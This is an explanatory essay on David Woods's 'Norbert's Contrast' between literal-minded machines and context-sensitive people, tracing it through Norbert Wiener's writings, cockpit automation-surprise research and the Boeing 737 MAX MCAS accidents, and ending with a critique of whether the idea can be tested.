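# Norbert's Contrast: Literal-Minded Machines and Context-Sensitive People

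## What the contrast says, and what it takes from Norbert Wiener

Norbert's Contrast is a general claim about how machines differ from the people who work with them. David Woods, who studies human work and technology at the Ohio State University, published it in 2002. He published it again in 2006 in a book with Erik Hollnagel, with whom he founded the field the claim comes from. The name honours Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who coined the word "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. From the end of the Second World War until his death, Wiener wrote for the general public about what such machines might do to the people who relied on them.

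Woods (2002) makes the claim in a single sentence of *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. Woods describes artificial agents as "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are "context sensitive and have a stake in outcomes".

The field is cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of work in which people and machines together perceive, decide and act. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces it to a paper that Hollnagel and Woods wrote in 1983, a few years after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They define a cognitive system broadly, as anything "capable of anti-entropic behavior", or roughly, able to keep order despite disturbances. Both a person and a clever enough device qualify. A joint cognitive system combines one of these with another, or with the objects and rules it works with, into a single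 unit of people and machines that does the work. Two pilots, an autopilot and a checklist are an example. Because a successful landing depends on the whole unit, a designer needs to know what each member tends to be bad at, which the contrast is meant to describe. Woods based the contrast on field studies in places such as cockpits, and offered it as an alternative to treating a computer as a drop-in replacement for an erratic person.

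### The four terms and the rider

Woods defines none of the four terms in the 2002 paper. The meaning of "literal-minded" comes from a much later article, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024), which describes a machine that cannot tell whether its model matches "the world it is actually in". A world model, in this sense, is whatever a system uses to represent its situation, from the rich learned representations of a neural network to one sensor reading and a rule.

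A thermostat has the poor kind. If it hangs beside an open window in January, cold air may lower its reading to 15 degrees and cause the boiler to fire, although the rest of the room is already at 24. The thermostat has correctly followed its rule, which is to heat whenever the reading is below the setting. But it cannot detect that the reading no longer reflects the temperature of the rest of the room.

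"Disconnected from the world" means that the thermostat receives information through only one channel, which an engineer picked years earlier, so it has no way to detect anything else. A person sitting in the same room feels the heat, hears the traffic and sees the curtain move. Of the four terms, this one is the most vulnerable to technical change, because a program that can open web pages and switch on a camera has much more contact with the world than a thermostat does.

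Woods explains human context sensitivity as competence in handling "the tradeoffs and dilemmas of a changing, finite resource, uncertain world". *When Algorithms Dont Know* (2018), a traveller's account of a connection at Newark airport, gives a more concrete example. The airline texted the traveller that the onward flight had left, but it had not. The traveller supposed an algorithm had calculated that nobody could get between the terminals in time and had started the missed-connection procedure, which included removing the passenger from the list. The gate agent had the same list on her screen, but she could see the passenger at the desk and printed a new boarding pass. The example illustrates both halves of the contrast, but it is limited evidence, because the algorithm is the traveller's guess and most people who fly have also met a gate agent who says the system has closed the flight.

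Having a stake is a matter of motive. The owner of the flat, unlike the thermostat, pays for the gas and has to sit in the heat, and so will eventually check the window. Woods comes closest to explaining the phrase when describing how workers find ways around clumsy new equipment "because they are responsible to meet operational goals". On this reading, the stake explains why people bother to use the context they can see.

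Woods adds that people and computers start from opposite points and tend to drift back to them unless someone outside the system keeps up a "continued investment of effort and energy". People who quote the contrast tend to leave out this qualification. Sanderson, for instance, quotes only the sentence stating the contrast and calls it a "fundamental truth".

An engineer can make a thermostat appear to take account of draughts by fitting the window frame with a switch that cuts the boiler whenever the window opens. But if the switch corrodes, or someone props open the balcony door instead, the thermostat goes back to applying one rule to one reading until a person notices and does more work on it. By contrast, an airline can drill its gate agents to follow the list regardless of circumstances, but this takes training and supervision, and the agents start using their judgement again when the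 supervisor goes home.

With the rider, the claim is about defaults. It allows for a machine that handles context well, but predicts that someone outside the machine must keep working to maintain that ability. This makes the claim much more believable but harder to test. If a critic produces a context-sensitive machine, a defender can reply that its engineers put the sensitivity there and still maintain it. Woods gives no measure of effort that would distinguish a machine that has permanently moved away from its default from one that would return to it without continued work.

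### Literal-mindedness in Wiener

Woods credits the contrast to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book on cybernetics, but it is unclear which edition Woods used. Wiener reorganised the book for a second edition in 1954, and Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint of that edition, notes that it differs significantly from the first. In the 1954 text, Wiener writes that a decision-making machine without the power of learning "will be completely literal-minded". Woods's reference reads "Doubleday NY, 1950", which seems to mix the two editions. Wiener gives Houghton Mifflin as the 1950 publisher in a later footnote, and a library record for *The human use of human beings cybernetics and society* (1954) dates the Doubleday Anchor edition to 1954 and lists the chapter titles of the revision. Quite possibly, Woods used the revised book and took the word from it along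 with the idea.

In 1954, though, literal-mindedness was only part of what worried Wiener. He sorts decision-making machines into two types and names both after stories. The machine that cannot learn is of the Monkey's Paw type, after W. W. Jacobs's horror story about a talisman that grants wishes to the letter. The machine that can learn is the djinnee in the bottle, which worries Wiener because it "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. He uses chess to explain why. A learning machine will go on playing chess, however much its tactics change, if its designer builds in the legal moves as fixed constraints. If the designer leaves them out, it may turn without notice into a machine for doing something else.

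By the end of the decade, learning machines were no longer hypothetical. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science*, that IBM's checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. His main concern there is speed, because a machine that works faster than its owner can do its damage before the owner has the facts needed to stop it. He imagines a bottle factory whose controller aims only to maximize output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore warns, in the line people now mostly remember from the lecture, that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

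In the same lecture, Wiener calls the agencies of magic in folk tales "literal-minded", though he is a bit loose about which tales fit. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the boy gets exactly the water he asked for but has forgotten the word that stops the broom. The genie of the *Arabian Nights* has decided to kill whoever lets it out, and misreads nothing. Only "The Monkey's Paw" is clearly about the difference between what someone wishes for and how they word it.

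Wiener tells that story in full in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A sergeant-major back from India shows an English working family a dried paw that will grant three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the son works then comes to tell them that the machinery has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering £200 in sympathy. The mother has them wish the son back. Something knocks in the night, and they use the last wish to make it go away. Wiener comments that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

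Wiener then makes a claim he had not made ten years before, that automation, in particular automation "in which the devices learn", will probably be literal-minded in the same way. The learning machine, which he had earlier compared to a djinnee, now also has the literal-mindedness of the monkey's paw.

Wiener does not say why he changed the classification, but his definition of learning largely explains it. He says a system learns when it changes how it turns inputs into outputs so as to do better on some criterion of merit. Learning improves the method but leaves the criterion as the designer set it. A machine that learns to win a war game will get better at winning as the rules define it, and if that definition omits the survival of one's own side, more practice will not add it. Anyone who wants to apply the contrast to trained systems needs Wiener's 1964 version, because in 1954 he reserved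 "literal-minded" for machines that could not learn.

The human half of the contrast owes Wiener much less. He thought the brain outdid any machine of his day at the higher levels of logic. He expected this to last "for a long time at least", though the level at which the brain kept its lead would move upwards. That fits a claim about defaults. But he did not draw his line between people and machines. In the 1954 book he counts armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines whenever they use their members as "cogs and levers and rods", and adds that the "Monkey's Paw of skin and bone is quite as deadly" as one of steel. He also did not think that having a stake in the outcome makes people judge it accurately. In *God and Golem, Inc.* the people with most to lose from admitting that atomic war is pointless, among them the generals and the missile companies, give the lowest estimates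 of the damage it would do.

Woods could answer with the rider, since an army has to put a lot of effort into drill to get literal-minded soldiers. That seems right as far as it goes, and it even sounds like Wiener. Heims quotes Wiener describing human order as a set of enclaves in a universe that is running down, and saying that these enclaves will not last "by any momentum of their own". But Woods, not Wiener, put people as such on the good side of the comparison.

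### Misread requests and mistaken worlds

"Literal-minded" has so far described two different failures. In the fairy tales, the machine misreads the request, granting it as worded and missing what the person meant. In Dekker and Woods's definition, the machine has a mistaken world model, so it does what would be right in a different situation, even though the request may have been perfectly clear.

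The thermostat can have either failure without the other. If it is set to 20 degrees and hangs by an open window, it overheats the room because the draught makes its reading too low. The setting is what the owner wanted, but the reading is wrong. Now suppose the window is shut, the thermostat is moved to a better wall, and the owner goes away for two weeks. The reading is accurate, but the thermostat keeps an empty flat at 20 degrees, which is what the owner asked for but not what the owner wanted. A better sensor fixes only the first failure. Changing the instruction to "20 degrees when someone is home" fixes only the second, and it requires a way to tell whether someone is home.

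The distinction between the two failures is sharp for a thermostat but blurs as machines get more elaborate. Once a system has a model of its owner's wishes, one can describe a misread request as an error in that model, and the two failures start to look like one. When an assistant has to work out what its user wants from a two-line message, it takes some argument to say which failure has happened. The engineer still has to know, in order to decide whether to fix what the machine takes in or what people ask of it.

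Some of the idea of a mistaken world model is in Wiener, though mostly in passing. In his 1960 lecture, he says the checkers programs were clumsy at finishing games because most of them weighed moves the same way throughout, and weights that suit a crowded board are less relevant on a nearly empty one. *God and Golem, Inc.* has an example in which what the person wants is unambiguous. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first car to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree coming.

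Wiener comes nearest to the failure Dekker and Woods describe in a page on war games in the same book. He writes that armies have always played war games, and that the games have always lagged behind real war. With atomic weapons the lag is total, because nobody has experienced a war in which both sides use them. Even if its aims were written down flawlessly, a machine that learned from such a game would be prepared for the wrong war. Dekker and Woods write that people have been warning about literal-minded automation, in their sense of the term, for over 70 years. The 1954 text supports them on the word and the general alarm, but Wiener spends only a page or two on the particular failure they describe and most of the rest on the monkey's paw.

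## From cockpit surprises to a general law, 1980s to 2006

The contrast Woods published in 2002 rested on about twenty years of research on people working with automation, much of it in airliners. In the 1980s airlines took up "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly most of the route once the pilots had typed it in. Earl Wiener (1989), a University of Miami researcher and a different person from Norbert Wiener, found that pilots were enthusiastic about the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

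### How an automation surprise unfolds

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways for the pilots of a Boeing 737-300 to change altitude, which use different modes. A mode is a setting that determines the automation's target and the controls it uses to get there. The pilots can set a target altitude on a panel, or type a series of targets into a keyboard unit for the computer to follow in turn. The system also changes modes automatically, both when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and to keep the aircraft safe. If the pilots select too steep a climb, for instance, it stops following the climb rate they chose and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed.

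The main sign of such a change is a short label on the flight display. If nobody notices it, the crew keep working with an outdated picture of the automation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, when it flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, or past the point where it should have started down. This is an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its supervisors did not expect and cannot readily explain. The crew lacked mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do.

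A crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how small an action can lead to an accident. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle, any altitude limits entered earlier no longer apply, and the aircraft maintains speed by descending. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was, so had no reason to expect a mode change and did not look for one. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the accident that did most to draw attention to mode confusion happened four years later at Nagoya. The US Federal Aviation Administration said that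 the crew of an Airbus A300 and its autopilot took "conflicting actions" in that accident.

Earl Wiener liked to say that pilots in these cockpits most often ask three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Woods (1994) offered a diagnosis in the keynote address *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, saying that systems that automate mental work are often "strong, silent and non-directable". By 1998 the last term had softened to "difficult to direct".

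Strength is the automation's authority to act on its own. A strong system can carry out a long sequence of actions without further instructions, or overrule a pilot's input to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Silence is easiest to see when something is slowly going wrong. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can correct for the uneven lift for a long time, and the crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human copilot would have remarked that the controls were getting heavy. Woods and Sarter complain that people directing the automation can often only leave it the whole job or take the whole job back, usually when things are already deteriorating.

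Their remedies are observability and directability. Observability is how easily people can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Putting the data somewhere in the cockpit is not enough, since the label for open descent was on the display at Bangalore. Adding alarms is not the solution either, because if a sound played whenever the autopilot adjusted the trim, pilots would hear it for every harmless correction and soon want to switch it off. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that show when the automation is struggling or nearing its limits, which requires someone to define what counts as struggling. Directability is how easily people can change what the automation is doing as conditions change, without switching it off.

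### Twenty pilots and a diagnostic computer

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots understood these systems by putting 20 airline pilots, one at a time, through an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown this aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were just finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what each pilot did. At quiet moments, the experimenters also asked what the pilot expected the automation to do next.

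Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on the unusual ones. Before take-off, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power, is still moving the throttle levers towards take-off power, and pilots cannot override it by hand until 64 knots. If they pull the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, and left the autothrottle on. The other four disconnected it at once, though one did so only because it seemed to be standard procedure.

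Later in the flight the experimenters cut the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Pilots would need to leave the automatic approach mode quickly if a controller turned them away from another aircraft, but only three of the 20 could name all three ways to do so, and seven could not name any.

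These results do not show how often such gaps cause trouble in ordinary flying. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems they had already found in a survey and in training sessions, and they had no comparison group in an older cockpit. Woods and Sarter later acknowledged that such breakdowns happen only occasionally on real flights and mostly without serious consequences, which they attributed to pilots' skill at working around the automation. Still, the gaps were evidently common among pilots who flew the aircraft for a living, and some had been unaware of them, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this".

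The autothrottle is a good example of a literal-minded machine. It measures speed correctly and follows its rule, but it cannot detect that the pilot has abandoned the take-off. A person with a hand on the same levers would feel the pilot pull them back and stop pushing. The study also found a milder version of the fairy-tale failure, in which a machine carries out a request exactly as worded. Several pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it, and were surprised when nothing happened. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods point out that a human crew member would have understood from the target alone that the pilot wanted the aircraft to go there.

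But most of the mistaken beliefs in this study were pilots' beliefs about the automation, which mostly had correct information about the aircraft. Sarter and Woods blamed poor feedback and training, and wrote that the problems were "not inherent in the technology itself" but came from how designers had fitted people and machines together. Their argument is about coordination, so on its own it gives only indirect support to a general claim about what machines are like.

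Better evidence of a machine with a mistaken world model comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) described how designers usually set them up. The program asks for data, the user fetches it, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The person becomes an interface between the machine and its environment, responsible for the outcome but with little practical power over it. Woods quotes a complaint about a program that laid out electronic circuits. It would take over the whole job and then leave five wires unconnected. The engineer did not know why it had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

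Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used a computer program to help diagnose faults in equipment. The program's designers expected the technicians just to gather data, but in cases the design had not allowed for, the technicians also needed to know the equipment and take an active part in the diagnosis. The program could follow its rules correctly in a case the rules did not fit, and the technician had to notice the mismatch. This is very close to what Dekker and Woods later meant by literal-mindedness.

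### The substitution myth and Fitts's list

After each incident, manufacturers told Woods and Sarter much the same thing, that the equipment had "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically. Both statements could be accurate, since a literal-minded machine does perform as designed. The usual conclusion was that machines should replace the people. Woods was responding to this when he attacked what he called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

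The autothrottle shows why Woods thought the belief was false. The pilot no longer has to move the levers, but now has to know the autothrottle's modes, keep track of which is active, and remember to disconnect it at 40 knots and that it can be overridden by hand at 70. These new tasks tend to become most demanding when the pilot is already busiest. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". An airline that expects automation to reduce the need for training is therefore probably mistaken.

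Woods traced the myth to a list the American psychologist Paul Fitts made in a 1951 report on air traffic control, comparing what people and machines each do better. Fitts judged people better at improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, force and repetitive work. Designers used such lists to divide a job, giving each task to whichever did it better. Woods thought this assumed that a job can be split into separate tasks and that a designer can swap people and machines for each other.

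The contrast looks a lot like a Fitts list, with one column for machines and one for people, and "context sensitive" is close to "exercising judgement". Woods offered it as an alternative because he meant it for a different use. He intended designers to ask what the person and the machine need from each other: how the person will find out that the machine is working from a mistaken model, and what the person can then do about it. A designer who reads it as a Fitts list will instead give the routine work to the machine and leave the person to watch for exceptions, which is roughly the arrangement that went wrong with the expert systems.

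This defence is fair, but it relies on the idea of a joint cognitive system, which comes from the rest of Woods's work. People who quote the contrast alone can easily miss it. Like any list of what machines are bad at, including Fitts's, the contrast may also go out of date as engineers improve machines. The rider about defaults gives Woods some protection that Fitts did not have.

### Laws that designers can ignore

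In 2002 Woods presented the contrast alongside four families of "laws that govern cognitive work". The laws of adaptation cover how people and systems adjust to surprise, and the laws of models cover how they use knowledge of the past to act on the future. The laws of collaboration are based on the fact that cognitive work always involves several parties. Under the laws of responsibility, which Woods found the most surprising, people create, run and modify even the most independent machine for human purposes.

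Woods reached these generalisations by abstracting from studies of particular workplaces. Sanderson describes the procedure, which goes back to work on nuclear plants around 1980. Researchers put recordings and incident reports on a timeline, redescribe what people did in more general terms, look for patterns across cases, and finally drop the references to the particular workplace. In one study of anaesthetists, researchers started from details such as syringes filled in advance and concluded that experienced practitioners make their later responses simpler by preparing for what might happen. Studies of doctors using automated devices in operating theatres revealed many of the same problems as the cockpit studies, which persuaded Woods that the pattern was not limited to aviation.

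The recurrence across such different workplaces is a strength of this research, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had not so often studied accidents, near misses and simulations designed to expose known problems. Such cases are useful for learning how coordination breaks down, but much less useful for learning how often it works.

The best-known law in the set is the law of stretched systems, according to which people use any improvement to work faster and do more, so the system ends up as close to its limits as before. Woods supports it with a review of military equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had meant much of that equipment to reduce operators' burden and fatigue, but commanders used it to demand more from the operators.

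Designers can ignore laws of this kind, and Woods concedes that the laws "appear optional", but he says that the consequences of breaking them are not. For example, an engineer can give an autopilot more authority without making it any easier to observe, but Woods and Sarter would predict automation surprises.

Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that researchers can often foresee what kind of error a design will produce, but are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be. Predictions of the kind of error are still useful to designers, because they are often enough to suggest what to change.

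The contrast fits this pattern less well than the laws beside it. By Sanderson's count, it appears as a fifth category in the 2006 book. As usually quoted, it describes two sorts of agent but does not predict what will happen if a designer does something. It becomes a prediction only when the rider is added. After the 737 MAX accidents, a separate dispute arose over whether anyone could show such ideas to be wrong.

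### How context-sensitive are people?

The evidence so far has mostly concerned the machine half of the contrast. The simulator study also provides some evidence on the human half, because some tasks let the pilots choose between modes. When asked to follow a radio bearing away from an airport at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the quick panel controls. Five of the six trainees chose to program the computer, which meant more typing with their eyes down. In an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when there was more time, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer and most of the trainees used the panel.

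Sarter and Woods conclude that experienced pilots learn to fit the mode to the situation, while newcomers tend to use the highest level of automation regardless. The claim about experienced pilots is well supported, but the claim about newcomers does not match their own figures, since the trainees chose the simpler panel controls in two of the three tasks that offered a choice. Six trainees are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. But if the experienced pilots' sensitivity to context came from practice, people do not have it by default in an unfamiliar cockpit.

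Smith and colleagues, including Woods, looked at the same difference among paramedics in 2013. According to Sanderson, they gave more and less experienced paramedics two simulated emergencies based on real cases. In one, a middle-aged man's chest pain at first suggested a heart attack, but he had a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The paramedic had to notice the signs and revise the diagnosis. In the other, two people had been shot. One was unresponsive with a head wound and slowly getting worse. The other was talking but had a chest wound that might suddenly become critical. The paramedic had to recognize that the second patient was at more immediate risk and divide the work with a less qualified partner, played by a member of the research team.

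The chest-pain case is a good test of context sensitivity because the first diagnosis is reasonable. A paramedic who follows the heart-attack procedure correctly will be treating the wrong condition, like the thermostat by the open window. The researchers transcribed the recordings and reviewed them several times for patterns of reasoning that distinguished the more experienced paramedics from the rest. Sanderson retells the study for its method and gives no scores, so it supports the human half of the contrast mainly by showing what the skill consists of. Comparing levels of experience also assumes that people have the skill in different degrees.

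People often fail to revise their assessments in this way. In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and Woods wrote about fixation errors, in which people hold on to a wrong assessment of a situation despite evidence against it. A fixated paramedic would keep treating the heart and explain away each sign that pointed to the lung. Woods had noted in 1985 that people in this state stop considering alternatives too early, and doubted that a computer offering its own answer would help. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) has a section on fixation, and one of its premises is that the same factors govern expertise and error. That seems plausible here, because a paramedic who quickly recognises a heart attack is usually right, but the same quickness makes the embolism easy to miss.

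Fixation is a more serious problem for the contrast than Woods seems to have acknowledged. Woods and Cook explain human error by "local rationality", the idea that people do what makes sense given their knowledge, their goals and the part of the situation they have taken in, even when it later proves wrong. Without the goals, this is nearly the definition of literal-mindedness. Having a stake in the outcome doesn't prevent fixation either, since the pilots at Bangalore fixated even though their own lives were at risk.

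Woods and Cook offer a partial defence. Once people know how a case ended, the contrary evidence looks much more obvious than it did at the time. In one study they cite, anaesthetists judged the same care substandard when the patient had done badly and acceptable when the patient had not. Some of what investigators call fixation may therefore be hindsight. But hindsight can't explain why pilots in a simulator look straight at a display and take minutes to see that the glideslope has gone, because the experimenters decided in advance what there was to notice.

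As a claim about defaults, the human half of the contrast therefore has to be weaker than Woods's wording. People are not reliably sensitive to context, and in a specialised job they may need years of practice to become so. But they have some chance of discovering that they have misread a situation without anyone redesigning them, because they can notice signs nobody told them to look for, or listen to a colleague who sees the case differently. The Bangalore crew discovered their mistake ten seconds before impact, whereas the autothrottle in the simulator study would have kept pushing the levers forward until it reached 64 knots or somebody switched it off.

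## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents and the dispute over testing the idea, 2018 to 2025

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Dekker and Woods focused *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* on these accidents, which they treat as a compelling example of what a literal-minded machine can do. Two experimental researchers replied that they agreed with most of this account but doubted that anyone could test the idea behind it.

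### One faulty sensor and three flights

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

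The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Since the 1960s the 737 had kept its two sides largely separate, with the left-hand sensors feeding the captain's displays and the right-hand sensors feeding the first officer's. If the sides disagreed, the pilots had to notice and compare their displays. MCAS acted on its one reading without comparing it with the other side's.

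The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics replaced the left sensor with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. Their installation test did not reveal the error. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the flight recorders showed. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. The first officer sensibly asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, but only the speed was an independent check, because the altitude on a controller's screen comes from the aircraft's own transponder.

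When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought it back up with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, though they had no way of knowing that. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly the last few times.

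Each of these pushes would have been appropriate if the aircraft had been close to a stall. MCAS made the same kind of mistake as the thermostat by the open window, but it could move the tail of an airliner. Dekker and Woods say that MCAS had twice the pilots' strength, because for every input a pilot made on the elevator, the smaller surface the control column moves, it could make double that input in the opposite direction on the stabiliser. They add that it moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with the trim switches. The NTSB, however, says that pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with those switches at any time. The Lion Air crew did so for several minutes, but the switches could not keep MCAS stopped.

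MCAS could act repeatedly because a pilot's correction reset it, leaving it ready to act again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing designed it this way because it assumed that a pilot who used the trim switches would bring the aircraft fully back into balance. A human copilot whose captain had undone the same action 20 times would have asked what was wrong. Boeing also disabled a safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but MCAS had to be able to move it nose-down while a pilot was pulling.

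The pilots on the first accident flight did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX records that Boeing rejected an MCAS indicator light and planned to downplay the function. The usual cockpit question, "what is it doing?", was therefore even harder to answer than in the aircraft Woods and Sarter had studied, whose manuals at least named the modes.

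The flight the evening before gives some support to the human half of the contrast. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and noticed that it kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, cut the power again, and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. This crew had never heard of MCAS and knew no more about it than the crew that died the next morning, yet they worked out how to stop it. After landing, however, they reported the speed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or their use of the cut-off switches, so the most useful things they had learned did not reach the next crew.

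The Ethiopian crew had more guidance, because after the first accident the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to use the cut-off switches and leave them off. Their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. They discussed the switches after the second nose-down push and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. According to Dekker and Woods, it was also going so fast that the pilots could not overcome the air loads on the tail with the manual wheel. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The crew had at least partly worked out the problem but had no good way to act on what they knew.

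### Would a second sensor have been enough?

Many engineers would call this an ordinary design fault. Safety-critical systems normally do not depend on one sensor, but MCAS did, even though the aircraft had a correct sensor on its other side. A few lines of software comparing the two would have found differences of about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, and could have kept MCAS from acting on any of the three flights. People could also see the danger without Norbert Wiener's ideas. Dekker and Woods themselves report that a Boeing employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

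Dekker and Woods reply that mismatches between a machine's model and the world have many causes, and that fixing each one after an accident does not remove the general risk. They cite hidden dependencies in software as well as bad sensor readings. Such dependencies have led machines to give patients the wrong doses of radiation or drugs and have caused runaway trading in financial markets. Dekker and Woods also object to defining "the automation" as the control software alone. That definition puts the sensor outside MCAS, so people could claim that the automation had not failed.

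For these two accidents, the engineers seem to be right that comparing the sensors would have been enough to stop MCAS. It would not have stopped the other effects of the bad reading, because the same sensor also fed the stall warning and the calculations of airspeed and altitude. The crews would still have faced a shaking column and conflicting instruments, but in an aircraft they could fly. Two sensors can also be wrong in the same way, and when they disagree, software with only those two readings cannot tell which one is right. MCAS can switch itself off when the sensors disagree, since pilots seldom need it, but a function that has to keep working cannot.

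In 2019 Boeing announced that MCAS would compare the two sensors and act only if they agreed. It would also activate only once in response to a wrong reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not override it with the control column. The last two changes limit what MCAS can do, and would be needed only if it might still act in error.

The warning for disagreeing sensors is a less clear case. Dekker and Woods say that it did not work on 80% of the MAX fleet. The software displayed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, and Boeing said that about 20% of airlines had. The 80% probably comes from that figure, although it is a share of airlines rather than aircraft. Dekker and Woods also say that Boeing had known of the defect since 2015, while Boeing says it found the error in 2017, a few months after deliveries began.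 A working warning might not have helped a crew in the air much, because the checklist for it did not tell them to do anything, but it could well have helped the mechanics in Jakarta by giving them a reason to check the sensor that night.

Boeing's safety tests are the best evidence that the problem went beyond the sensor. To see what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, Boeing had pilots in a simulator respond to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, and concluded that pilots would quickly recognise it and follow the standard procedure. But the NTSB found that Boeing had simulated only the movement and not the bad sensor reading that might cause it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or with speed and altitude warnings at the same time. On the three real flights, each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. A designer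 who took Norbert's Contrast seriously would have tested the machine's wrong model of the world as well as the wrong action that followed from it. Dekker and Woods recommend roughly this when they ask engineers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a top-level failure in every risk analysis.

That is a practical reason to use the contrast. Dekker and Woods say that such incidents happen "regularly" and give examples from several industries. The examples show that the same pattern can arise from different causes, but not how often it does or whether it is becoming more common relative to the amount of automation in use.

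### The experimenters' objection

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* was one of 15 commentaries that the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published on an article by Skraaning and Jamieson, who run experiments with nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators. Their article asked what researchers mean by "automation failure". In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson say that Dekker and Woods's account of the MAX accidents largely agrees with their own. Like Dekker and Woods, they object to drawing the boundary of the automation too narrowly.

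They object to the vocabulary of strong, silent, literal-minded machines. They say they enjoy the storytelling at first, then doubt that it produces ideas "amenable to experimental testing", and they compare the effect to eating fast-digesting carbohydrates. The comparison is rude, but the criticism is serious because an experimenter needs to know what to change in the simulator and what to measure afterwards, and "literal-minded" specifies neither. Almost any accident involving automation fits the term once investigators know what the machine got wrong. If every possible machine would count as literal-minded, the accidents cannot support the claim that machines are literal-minded.

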